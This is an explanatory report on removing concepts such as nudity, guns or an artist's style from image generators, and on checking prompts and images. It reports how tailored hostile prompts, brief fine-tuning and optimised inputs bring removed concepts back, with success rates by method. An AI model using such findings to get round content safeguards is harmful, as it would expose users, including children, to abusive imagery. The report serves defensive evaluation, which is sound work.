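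Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested a common kind of later training, in which a user teaches the model to draw a particular dog. They removed nudity, guns or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, including their own, SHACE. They then trained each edited model on four pictures of the dog, using the popular customisation techniques DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion.

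The table gives the results for nudity. The first four columns of figures show how often prompts that tend to produce nudity did so, without being optimised to attack the model. The last column shows how often hostile prompts tailored to the model succeeded, before and after DreamBooth. Co-Erasing removes the concept using images of it as well as text, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during the removal.

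| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion | Tailored hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 86% → 89% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% | 94% → 95% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% | 92% → 94% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% | 38% → 38% |
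| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 14% → 26% |

The detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so the changes in its counts are more informative than the counts themselves. Co-Erasing and SHACE looked equally good before the training on dog images. Afterwards, Co-Erasing produced nudity several times as often as SHACE, and more than three quarters of the tailored prompts succeeded against it. A publisher who tested the edited models only before that training would have had no reason to expect this difference.

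UCE's rate for nudity roughly doubled, whereas its celebrity removals had hardly changed in the 2024 study. This is probably because nudity, unlike a celebrity, has no single name for the formula to redirect.

For Van Gogh's style, the rate on ordinary prompts rose by no more than ten percentage points for any method. The results for guns fell in between. With ESD, guns appeared in 2 percent of images before the training on dog images, 24 percent after that training was done with DreamBooth, and 6 percent after it was done with LoRA.

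SHACE tries to remove concepts by editing parts of the model where later training is less likely to undo the change. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues found that some heads hardly change during fine-tuning, and that in edited models these heads end up closer to their original behaviour than the other heads do. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and edits the model elsewhere.

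Their own comparison only partly supports this explanation. When they protected no heads, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after DreamBooth, compared with 0 to 6 percent for SHACE. But the rate rose only from 2 to 4 percent when they protected 30 random heads, and from 0 to 4 percent when they protected the 30 least stable heads. Choosing stable heads did help against tailored hostile prompts, though most of that advantage existed before the DreamBooth training on dogs. Protecting some heads seems to matter more for persistence than which heads are chosen.

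A model edited with SHACE can still learn, since its pictures of the new dog were as faithful as those from an unedited model. Even when Li and colleagues trained for three times as long, guns appeared in no more than 8 percent of images. They tested only versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, so the results may not hold for Flux or other newer designs.

### Deleted or only harder to reach

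Four pictures of a dog contain no information about nudity. If a model generates nudity again after training on them, the removal must have left much of the information needed to do so in its weights.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, an earlier study, tried to restore removed concepts on purpose. They used ESD and UCE to remove ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, then retrained the edited models in two ways. One relied on signals that Liu and Zhang describe as still present in the edited model, and the other supplied pictures of the object. A classifier gave these average recognition rates:

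| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After removal | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| Retrained using the model's own signals | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| Retrained on pictures of the object | 47.0% | 58.3% |

The first kind of retraining is better evidence that the knowledge was dormant, because with the second the model may have learned the object again from the pictures. Chain saws, for instance, were recognisable in 77 percent of the original model's images but in 98.5 percent after UCE and retraining, so the pictures probably taught the model something new. A model that had never learned the object would be a useful comparison, but Liu and Zhang compare their results only with the original. In the runs they timed, recovery took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

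Other tests check for surviving knowledge without changing any weights. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a removal might only redirect the prompt, so that the model avoids the concept but can still draw it, or it might make the concept unlikely whatever the input. To tell these apart, they ran several tests on ten objects and three styles. In one, an optimiser searched for an input vector that brought the concept back. In another, the original model completed the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture.

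| Method | Plain prompts | Optimised input | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All six methods seemed to remove the concept when tested with plain prompts. The other tests show that UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly redirected the prompt rather than deleting the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the target concept, came closest to deleting it, but gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues found no method that removed a concept as thoroughly as gradient ascent without such damage.

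UCE's results also show that a removal can last without deleting the underlying knowledge. Its celebrity removals survived later training almost unchanged, but here a suitable input could still recover most of the knowledge.

Sometimes an ordinary prompt is enough to bring back the removed concept. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in a first test may still produce the concept when the random starting noise is different.

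### What a publisher can promise

A publisher can report how often the released model produced the concept on named tests, before and after named kinds of fine-tuning. Those results don't guarantee that the model is incapable of drawing the concept, or that versions made by other people won't produce it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no existing weight edit, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against deliberate retraining of the concept.

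Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after every adaptation. For a published model, only whoever adapts it can do this, and a company that tunes a model on photographs of its own products may not know that it needs to. They ask, but do not settle, whether the original developer or that company should be responsible if the removed concept returns. A publisher can at least warn users that fine-tuning may undo the removal and give them the tests to run.

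The timing of the removal matters as much as the method, because once people have downloaded the original model, an edited version protects only those who choose to use it. The edited version still has some value, since many businesses do not want their software to produce nudity by accident, and new users will often take the latest version. But the publisher cannot recall the old copies or the customised models that others have built from them, and people who want to generate the removed concept have no reason to switch.

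If a publisher removes the concept before the first release, as Black Forest Labs reports doing for some of its Flux models, nobody outside the company has an unedited copy. Users who want the concept then have to find prompts that still produce it or retrain the model. Liu and Zhang's results suggest that restoring the concept by retraining is easy after ESD or UCE. It may be harder after a method that resists both fine-tuning and optimised inputs, though such a method would probably reduce image quality somewhat. The publisher must also keep the original weights private, because a leak would give users an unedited copy, just as if the model had been edited after release.

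## Why the methods need the weights, and what can be done without them

A company that never releases its weights does not have to worry about users retraining the model or restoring the original text encoder. But then only the company and its chosen hosts can remove a concept. For example, a small firm that builds a children's drawing app on a closed image service might want stricter rules than the service applies, but it controls only which prompts it sends and which images it shows.

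### What each method needs

The table lists what each main kind of method reads from a model, calculates and changes. The last column gives the first step the firm could not carry out.

| Method | Reads | Calculates | Changes | Where an outsider gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the text encoder (Diff-QuickFix) | one encoder matrix and the vectors that reach it | a new matrix | that matrix | installing it, or reading the old one if the encoder is private |
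| Trained text encoder (HiRM) | the encoder's weights and its last block's activations | gradients | the encoder's first block | the same |
| Encoder trained on hostile prompts (AdvUnlearn) | the encoder's weights and the denoiser's noise predictions | hostile prompts, then gradients through both networks | the encoder's weights | getting the noise predictions |
| Formula for cross-attention (UCE, RECE) | text vectors, key and value matrices | new matrices | those matrices in every cross-attention layer | reading the old matrices |
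| Formula based on activations (CASE) | the outputs of the cross-attention layers | the concept's main directions | key and value matrices | recording the outputs |
| Fine-tuning (ESD, Concept Ablation) | noise predictions | gradients | the denoiser's weights | getting the noise predictions |
| Replaced layer (BLOCK) | what enters and leaves one layer | a new network that imitates the layer | the whole layer | recording what leaves the layer |
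| Steering (Safe Latent Diffusion) | the noise prediction at every step | a corrected prediction | no weights, only the calculation as it runs | getting the noise predictions |

An outside firm can carry out more of some methods than others. If the service discloses that it uses a published text encoder, the firm could download the same encoder and train it with HiRM on its own computer, because HiRM's loss uses neither images nor the denoiser. But the firm could not install the edited encoder in the service.

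The firm gets stuck much sooner with UCE. It could calculate the text vectors for "Kelly McKernan" and "art" with the published encoder, but the formula also uses the service's old key and value matrices, both to compute the anchor's outputs and to preserve the protected concepts. The firm cannot get those matrices from the finished images.

An outsider cannot use Safe Latent Diffusion on a closed model, even though the method leaves the weights unchanged. It has to correct the noise prediction at every step, and the service returns only the final image.

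### What a tuning service could allow

The host of a tuning service chooses the loss and which layers to train, so customers can't use UCE's formula or ESD's reversed guidance. But Kumari and colleagues tried a slower alternative that needs only ordinary training, in which they trained the model on "Grumpy Cat" prompts paired with pictures of other cats.

A customer could try the same thing if the service accepts captions with the images and trains on enough of them. It would not work with a service that takes only a few photographs of one product or one dog. To remove nudity, the customer would have to pair captions that mention nudity with pictures of clothed people, and a host that screens its training data might well reject them. Any removal would apply only to the customer's own version of the model.

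Letting customers tune the model is also a risk for the owner, because training on a few unrelated pictures could bring back a removed concept, as it did in Stable Diffusion. But unlike the publisher of a downloadable model, the owner can repeat its safety tests after each customer's training run.

### The claim that these methods cannot scale

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the prompt-based defence DiSCO in August 2026, justify it partly by arguing that defences inside the model "fundamentally cannot scale to proprietary models". This is true for the firm with the drawing app, which cannot apply ESD, RECE or an edited text encoder to someone else's closed model, however much computing power it has.

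The owner of a proprietary model can still apply these methods, because the owner can read its matrices, record its activations and compute gradients, just as anyone can with Stable Diffusion. The sentence therefore doesn't imply that the methods would fail on a proprietary model whoever applied them. Keeping the weights private limits who can use them but doesn't change how the network calculates an image. A model's design does matter, as the uneven results on Flux showed, but Flux would be just as awkward for its owner to edit if its weights were secret.

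Research on concept removal often assumes a setting much like a closed service. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which studies models that generate an image in only a few steps, defines the defender as someone who modifies a pretrained model. In most of its tests, the attacker controls only the prompts, whereas users of a downloadable model can also change the weights.

The study also found that removal worked significantly less well on all the few-step models it tested. Xiahou and colleagues had seen the same with ESD, which had essentially no effect on SDXL-Turbo. These fast models are cheaper to run, so a company with millions of users has a reason to prefer them, and it might find that a published method barely works on the version it serves. The problem would affect an open fast model just as much.

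Another reason Zhang and colleagues give for avoiding weight edits is that developers may have to repeat them as they find new failures. This is a fairly small burden for a model's owner, because a RECE edit takes seconds, far less time than testing the new version would. The owner of a closed model would still have to try concept removal and measure the result to know how well it works on that model.

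### Checking prompts and images

The firm can check prompts before they reach the service, images after they come back, or both. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free, rate-limited check that accepts both text and images. It returns a score for each category of harmful content as well as a yes-or-no flag, so a firm with young users could set a stricter limit than the default. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, describes a prompt detector that compares meanings instead of matching words. Its operator can add new concepts to the blocked list as they come up, without retraining anything.

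OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for how well such checks perform around a closed model. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, with several runs in the slower "thinking" mode. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the forbidden images each check would have stopped.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
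|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, but in standard mode the prompt check stopped 60 images that the image check would have let through.

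The thinking mode produced far fewer bad images because OpenAI had trained its model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, but the share of bad images that would have reached users hardly changed. The requests that still got past the model seem to have been the subtle ones, which were also harder for the checks to catch. A company that adds concept removal to a filtered service might likewise see a large drop in the unsafe images its model generates but a much smaller drop in those its users see.

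These checks use only the prompt and the image, so an outside developer could build similar ones, though probably not as good. The test used only hostile prompts, so it does not measure how often the checks block harmless requests. Such mistakes matter less in a children's app than in a tool that doctors or artists use.

### Checking for child sexual abuse material

Image checks are especially important for child sexual abuse material, because nobody can legally generate it to test whether a removal worked. The usual technique, hash matching, compares an image with digital fingerprints of known material, so it is little use against a generator, whose images are new. A classifier has to judge those images instead.

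On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of this material, helped train and evaluate the classifier, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The classifier also gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other broadly available classifier does.

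OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would be about twice as likely to show abuse, which would halve the distressing work of reviewing false alarms. In early tests at fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations.

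The classifier performs much worse than its average on images of Black people. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed abusive images of Black people two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, and note that no other developer of such a classifier has published a comparable document. Rival classifiers may be better or worse. Until someone has measured this, a service that relies on any of these classifiers should assume that it misses some children more often than others.

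The firm with the drawing app could use OpenAI's classifier without access to any generator's weights, but it would have to apply. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must show that they can review flagged images and report them to the clearinghouse. ROOST's free tool, Coop, handles both tasks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, also lists classifiers from Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn.

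### Rewriting the prompt

Blocking a request leaves the user with nothing, even if the request was mostly harmless. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a system called VALOR that rewrites the prompt instead. It works as follows:

1. The software looks for blocked words, then compares the meaning of the prompt with a list of unsafe phrases. It also looks for combinations that are offensive only together, such as pole dancing and a session of congress.
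2. A grammar parser looks for negations. An image model given "naked running is forbidden" may draw naked runners, because it does not understand the prohibition.
3. If any check raises an alarm, a language model rewrites the prompt, with instructions that depend on the kind of problem. All other prompts go through unchanged.
4. A classifier examines the image. If it looks unsafe, the software adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and generates the picture again.

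None of these steps uses or changes the generator's internals. Zhao and colleagues compared VALOR with weight edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from the forum 4chan and the sexual prompts from I2P.

| Method | Safe images, 4chan prompts | Safe images, I2P sexual prompts | CLIP-Score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 67.9% | 24.65 |
| ESD | 97.8% | 90.7% | 23.41 |
| RECE | 96.2% | 92.9% | 23.40 |
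| VALOR | 99.6% | 92.7% | 24.65 |

Zhao and colleagues say that VALOR did best on both sets of prompts, but RECE was slightly ahead on I2P, by too little to matter. VALOR's real advantage is in the last column. A weight edit applies to every prompt, so it can slightly worsen a picture of a bicycle, while VALOR doesn't change the bicycle prompt unless its checks wrongly flag it.

Whether the system is usable depends on the quality of those checks. In one test, a version without detection rewrote every prompt, including the harmless ones. In a test of ambiguously worded prompts, VALOR missed about a third of the unsafe ones with a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, but fewer than one in ten with most of the larger models. Rewriting added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

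VALOR's tests used Stable Diffusion and PixArt-α, which have public weights, but its design would be easy to adapt to a closed service because it needs only a prompt to rewrite and an image to inspect.

### Searching for safer wording

Zhang and colleagues designed DiSCO for prompts that rewriting does not fix. They call a prompt "benign adversarial" if it passes a text check but produces an unsafe image at least half the time. The word "zombie", an example from Zhao and colleagues, is innocent but can lead to a gory picture. A language model that reads only the text may find nothing to change, so DiSCO examines the generated images.

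Before the first search, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe images from the target system. The search then runs in this order:

1. The system generates an image from the prompt as usual. If a safety check finds nothing wrong, the user gets that image and the search never starts.
2. If the check flags the image, a language model proposes four different tokens to add to the end of the prompt.
3. The system makes a rough draft image for each of the four extended prompts, and the software scores the drafts.
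4. The language model proposes four more tokens for each of the four prompts, which gives 16 new prompts and 16 new drafts. The software keeps the four with the highest scores.
5. It repeats this until it has added 12 tokens, then generates the final image from the best prompt.

The score of an extended prompt $\hat p$ is

$$J(\hat p) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{x \in S}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{x \in U}\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x)\big)$$

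Here $\hat x$ is the draft image and $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder. At every step, the software randomly picks $R = 8$ labelled safe images for $S$ and $R = 8$ labelled unsafe images for $U$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Suppose one draft has an average cosine of 0.62 with the safe images and 0.58 with the unsafe ones, and another has 0.60 and 0.48. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.06, so the second ranks higher because it is much less like the unsafe images and only slightly less like the safe ones.

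The formula does not compare the draft with the user's request. The added words usually change little, and the CLIP similarity between the old and new prompts was between 0.84 and 0.92. But Zhang and colleagues found that the search sometimes adds a subject that was very common in the training images, such as the Minions from the animated films. That subject then dominates the picture, which is safe but does not match the request.

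### How much DiSCO reduces unsafe images

The table gives attack success rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over four sets of hostile prompts.

| Model | Without DiSCO | With DiSCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.1% | 46.2% |
| After ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| After RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% |

Other groups report quite different scores for ESD and RECE, but in this comparison either weight edit alone worked far better than DiSCO alone. DiSCO helped most when added to an already edited model, where it removed well over half of the remaining failures, compared with less than a third on the unedited model. The best results therefore required access to the weights, even though DiSCO's main appeal is that it doesn't need them.

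An earlier version of the paper reported much stronger results, with the average for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 falling from about 49 to 7 percent. The revision changed several settings, but its tests suggest that these matter little, since longer additions, a different pool of labelled images and more careful drafts each changed the result by only a few percentage points. The hostile prompts or the detector may also have changed, because the unedited model's starting rates are different. The newer, weaker figures are safer to use.

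DiSCO did better on readable hostile prompts written by a language model. The share of images that NudeNet flagged fell from 38.5 to 12.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 23.5 to 6.3 percent for Flux. But the main tests are a poor measure of the problem DiSCO was built for. Several of the hostile prompts listed in the appendix contain explicit words that a simple word list would block, so they are not benign as Zhang and colleagues define the term.

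A more basic objection is that DiSCO uses NudeNet both to decide when to start and to judge whether the final image counts as a failure. A service that withheld every flagged image would have an attack success rate of zero by this measure. On the unedited model, about two thirds of the flagged prompts still gave a flagged image after the search, so a service using DiSCO would still have to check the results and withhold most of them. DiSCO's advantage over an ordinary image filter is that it produces a usable picture for the remaining third.

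A better argument for adding DiSCO is that one set of labelled images can cover many kinds of harm. On ordinary I2P prompts from all seven categories, including violence and self-harm, the broader classifier Q16 flagged an average of 35.6 percent of the images from a model that had been edited with RECE to remove only nudity. Adding DiSCO lowered the average to 18.4 percent. An owner could therefore get some protection against content it has not yet tried to remove.

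### Using DiSCO on a closed service

Each flagged prompt requires 180 drafts, four in the first round and 16 in each of the next eleven. On one graphics card, the search and the final image together took 72 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a fast version of Flux, they took 123 seconds, about 190 times as long as generating a single image. If only 1 percent of prompts trigger the search, the average wait on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rises only from 2.8 to about 3.5 seconds, but users whose prompts trigger it still wait more than a minute. Using 60 drafts instead of 180 would save most of that time with little loss of safety. On prompts that were initially unsafe, it left 67.6 percent unsafe instead of 63.1 percent.

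The firm with the drawing app has to buy every draft image. Zhang and colleagues generate drafts quickly by running only four denoising steps for each, but someone who can only send prompts and receive images can't control the number of steps. With the full 50 steps, the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took nearly seven minutes instead of one.

The 25 unsafe images are a bigger obstacle. They have to come from the target system, and a service that checks its images before showing them, as OpenAI's does, will block them. The same check would withhold some of the drafts, so CLIP could not score them. The firm could count a withheld draft as a failure and take unsafe images from an open model. This might work, but it would be a different method from the paper's. DiSCO therefore fits best where the service is closed but its filters are weak or absent, and the larger companies do not describe their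 filters that way.

Zhang and colleagues did not test that case or any other closed service. All eight systems in the paper and its appendix are Stable Diffusion or Flux models, with or without an added defence. DiSCO is "strictly black-box" in that it never reads the models' weights, but the researchers ran the models themselves, controlled the number of steps, and had no one withholding the results.

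The owner of a closed model faces none of these obstacles. It can collect unsafe images from its own generator, choose the number of steps and run the drafts on its own machines. But the owner can also make a RECE edit, which is done once and doesn't slow down image generation. It would make sense to start with that edit and keep the 180 drafts for prompts that still produce unsafe images.

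## Which deployed image generators the methods can reach

A removal method changes a deployed image generator only if someone who holds its weights applies it. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could do this for some generators, but only one company can do it for others.

People who download a model and run it on their own computers are users with white-box access. But many people use downloadable models through a web page where someone else runs them. These users can only send prompts, while the page's operator can change the weights. NVIDIA's page for one such model, *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, points to a set of guardrails that check the prompt before generation and the image afterwards. With ChatGPT or Midjourney, the company that trained the model also runs it, and nobody else can edit it.

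Models with licensed weights fall between open and closed ones. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), companies can license FLUX weights, fine-tune them on their own data and run the result on their own machines. A licensee can therefore edit a model that the public can't download.

You can't always tell from a product's name who trained the model it uses. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that Black Forest Labs names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the companies building on its models. Grok, the chatbot on X, also used the company's FLUX model after FLUX launched in 2024. If Black Forest Labs suppresses a concept before it supplies a model, products built on that model start with the concept suppressed.

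### Current systems and their owners

FLUX 3.1 Image came out on 3 December 2026 as a paid service. The newest FLUX model with downloadable weights is from October, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) compares it with Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which is also downloadable. OpenAI released its latest generator on 4 November, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Google sells its image models under the name Nano Banana. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies Nano Banana 2 as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and Black Forest Labs compares FLUX 3.1 Image with Nano Banana 2.1.

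Two of these owners describe their safeguards in some detail. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company suppresses concepts in its model weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data and checks on prompts and images. The table is current as of 5 December 2026.

| System and owner | Version | How people use it | Who could apply a removal | What the owner discloses |
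|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX (Black Forest Labs) | FLUX 3 Image Klein, October 2026 | download or hosted service | the owner and anyone who downloads it | filtered training data for FLUX 3; concept suppression for FLUX.2 |
| FLUX (Black Forest Labs) | FLUX 3.1 Image, December 2026 | the owner's service | the owner and companies that license the weights | as above |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | 3.5, 2024 | download or hosted service | the owner and anyone who downloads it | filtered training data for version 2; version 3.5 not checked |
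| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | 2.1, current in October 2026 | download or hosted service | the owner and anyone who downloads it | not checked |
| HunyuanImage (Tencent) | 3.0, tested by February 2026 | download or hosted service | the owner and anyone who downloads it | not checked |
| ChatGPT Images (OpenAI) | 2.6, November 2026 | the owner's service | OpenAI | filtered training data and blocking for version 2.5 |
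| Gemini image models (Google) | Nano Banana 2.1, current in December 2026 | the owner's service | Google | not checked |
| Midjourney (Midjourney) | not checked | the owner's service | Midjourney | not checked |
| Grok's image generator (xAI) | not checked | the owner's service | xAI | not checked |

Where an entry is "Not checked", the owner may or may not have published something on the subject. The fourth column covers only access. Someone who can edit Qwen-Image may still have to adapt a method written for Stable Diffusion 1.4 substantially, as was necessary for Flux.

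### An owner that suppresses concepts before release

Some members of the Black Forest Labs team had earlier worked on Stable Diffusion. The company's February 2026 account covers the five downloadable models of the FLUX.2 family, which are FLUX.2 [dev] and four smaller models called [klein].

Black Forest Labs first filtered several kinds of nude and pornographic material out of the training data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against online child abuse, helped it remove known abuse images. After training, the company fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. It aimed to stop both written requests and uploaded photographs from producing sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented.

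Such targets are more complicated than Van Gogh's style or even nudity, because an intimate image of a real person combines nudity with that person's identity, and each can be lawful by itself. The company raises this problem when describing its data filtering, which is meant to leave the model with fewer features to combine. It does not name its fine-tuning method, which could resemble ESD, Concept Ablation or something unpublished.

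Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of the models with about 3,800 prompts. Some were direct requests for forbidden images and others were disguised ones. A separate group of prompts included photographs to alter, whereas the published tests of ESD, UCE and similar methods mostly used text alone. Human labelers judged the images.

The fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The [klein] models, which the company expects people to run most often on their own computers, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

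Cinder also ran the tests on other companies' downloadable models, and the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence for concept suppression than the comparison between versions, because the other models also differed in training data and design. Comparing versions of the same model removes most of those differences, but some may remain because the company also compressed several of the models between tests, and compression can change what a model can draw.

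The post gives failure rates relative to the most vulnerable model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it shows that FLUX.2 did much better than its rivals but not how often it failed. The models also seem to have been tested on the same prompts, which is usually an easier test than prompts tailored to each model.

As evidence of retention, Black Forest Labs cites Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their images. These ratings would show a general loss of quality but would barely change if a model got worse at swimwear or classical sculpture. The labelers classified some outputs as potential child abuse material, and the post does not explain how the testers dealt with the legal ban on generating it.

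The most important gap in the evaluation is what happens when people modify the models after downloading them. Black Forest Labs says the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as fine-tuning or added adapters. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those in other models, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power.

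That expectation is plausible, apart from any effect of fine-tuning, because a model that saw few explicit images in its original training has less to recover, and someone would have to teach it the rest. Stable Diffusion had learned nudity from its training data before anyone tried to remove it, so a little unrelated training could bring it back. How much FLUX.2 learned despite the filtering is unknown, but the large effect of the fine-tuning suggests that there was still a good deal to suppress.

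Black Forest Labs also relies on filters to catch what the fine-tuning missed. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation could stop nearly all the remaining failures. The company's licences for its most capable downloadable models require such filters. The two smallest models have an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require them. Someone running a model at home can switch the filter off regardless of the licence.

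### What is known of FLUX 3

The February results cover FLUX.2, and its successor needs its own tests. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) announced the new model family on 23 July, with access at first limited to selected users. FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio together, so it may well have learned unwanted concepts from material that earlier image models never saw.

EU law requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose AI model. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 16 July as the date FLUX 3 entered the EU market. It lists more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, and describes both collections as safety-filtered. It also states that the company used images generated by its earlier models for several purposes, including safety research.

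The form covers only training data, so the lack of any mention of fine-tuning to suppress a concept isn't evidence either way. Black Forest Labs may have treated FLUX 3 just as it treated FLUX.2, or it may have changed its approach.

Black Forest Labs released a base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein "built for fine-tuning", and popular tools for training LoRA adapters supported it from the first day. The model has 5.6 billion parameters and can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. If Black Forest Labs suppressed concepts in it, the suppression will have to survive the kind of training that restored removed concepts in Stable Diffusion.

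### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, describes several checks. A language model first examines the request and can refuse it before image generation starts. A second model then checks everything sent to the generator, including uploaded photographs, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also uses classifiers to keep explicit material out of the training data.

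OpenAI tested the whole service with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results for sexual prompts. Version 2.5 consists of two models, Sunburst and Flare.

| Result for sexual test prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 10.4% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Blocked | 87.6% | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| Forbidden image shown | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |

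Sunburst seems to have cut the failures to a quarter of the older version's, but the counts are very small. All nine percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts. If that was the size of the set, four forbidden images got through with the older version, one with Sunburst and two with Flare. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in the last row is statistically significant.

Across all categories, 77.0 percent of the prompts given to Sunburst ended in a safe image, as did 83.1 percent of the violence prompts. But for most sexual prompts, the service returned nothing.

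The card does not mention concept removal, so OpenAI does not present it as one of the safeguards behind these results, and outsiders have no published evidence with which to judge it. OpenAI may still have changed the generator's weights for safety without describing it. A company chooses what to include in its system card, and this one has a single paragraph about training, nearly all of it on data.

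The test results can't settle the matter either, because "blocked" can mean that OpenAI refused the request before it reached the generator or that OpenAI stopped a picture the generator had already drawn. If OpenAI refused the request, a generator that had lost the concept of nudity would get the same score as one that could draw it.

OpenAI's April card for version 2.0 was more informative on this point because it counted every forbidden image the model drew, including those the filters then caught. This means the generator could still produce some forbidden content at that time, whatever OpenAI had done to its weights. But the count covers all categories, so it is little help in judging nudity in particular.

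Version 2.6 has since replaced 2.5 as the newest model. OpenAI's system card index, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate card for 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards, so the September figures should not be used for the current model. OpenAI's users now create 4 billion images a week. The 0.52 percent figure does not apply to that total, because the test prompts are much more hostile than ordinary requests, but even one failure per million images would mean 4,000 failures a week.

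OpenAI could use concept removal to reduce such failures, and it might also be able to block fewer requests. For example, it could allow a request for a beach scene that a strict filter now rejects, if the generator reliably drew everyone in swimwear. The company would have to find a method that suits its model, whose design the card does not describe.

### What refusals reveal about a closed generator

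Google, Midjourney and xAI are in the same position with their own generators as OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell from how these services behave whether the companies have removed any concepts from the weights. Stan (2026) writes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse requests to undress someone in a photograph. Such a refusal could come from a prompt filter, an image filter or the model that handles the conversation, and the user sees much the same message whichever one it was.

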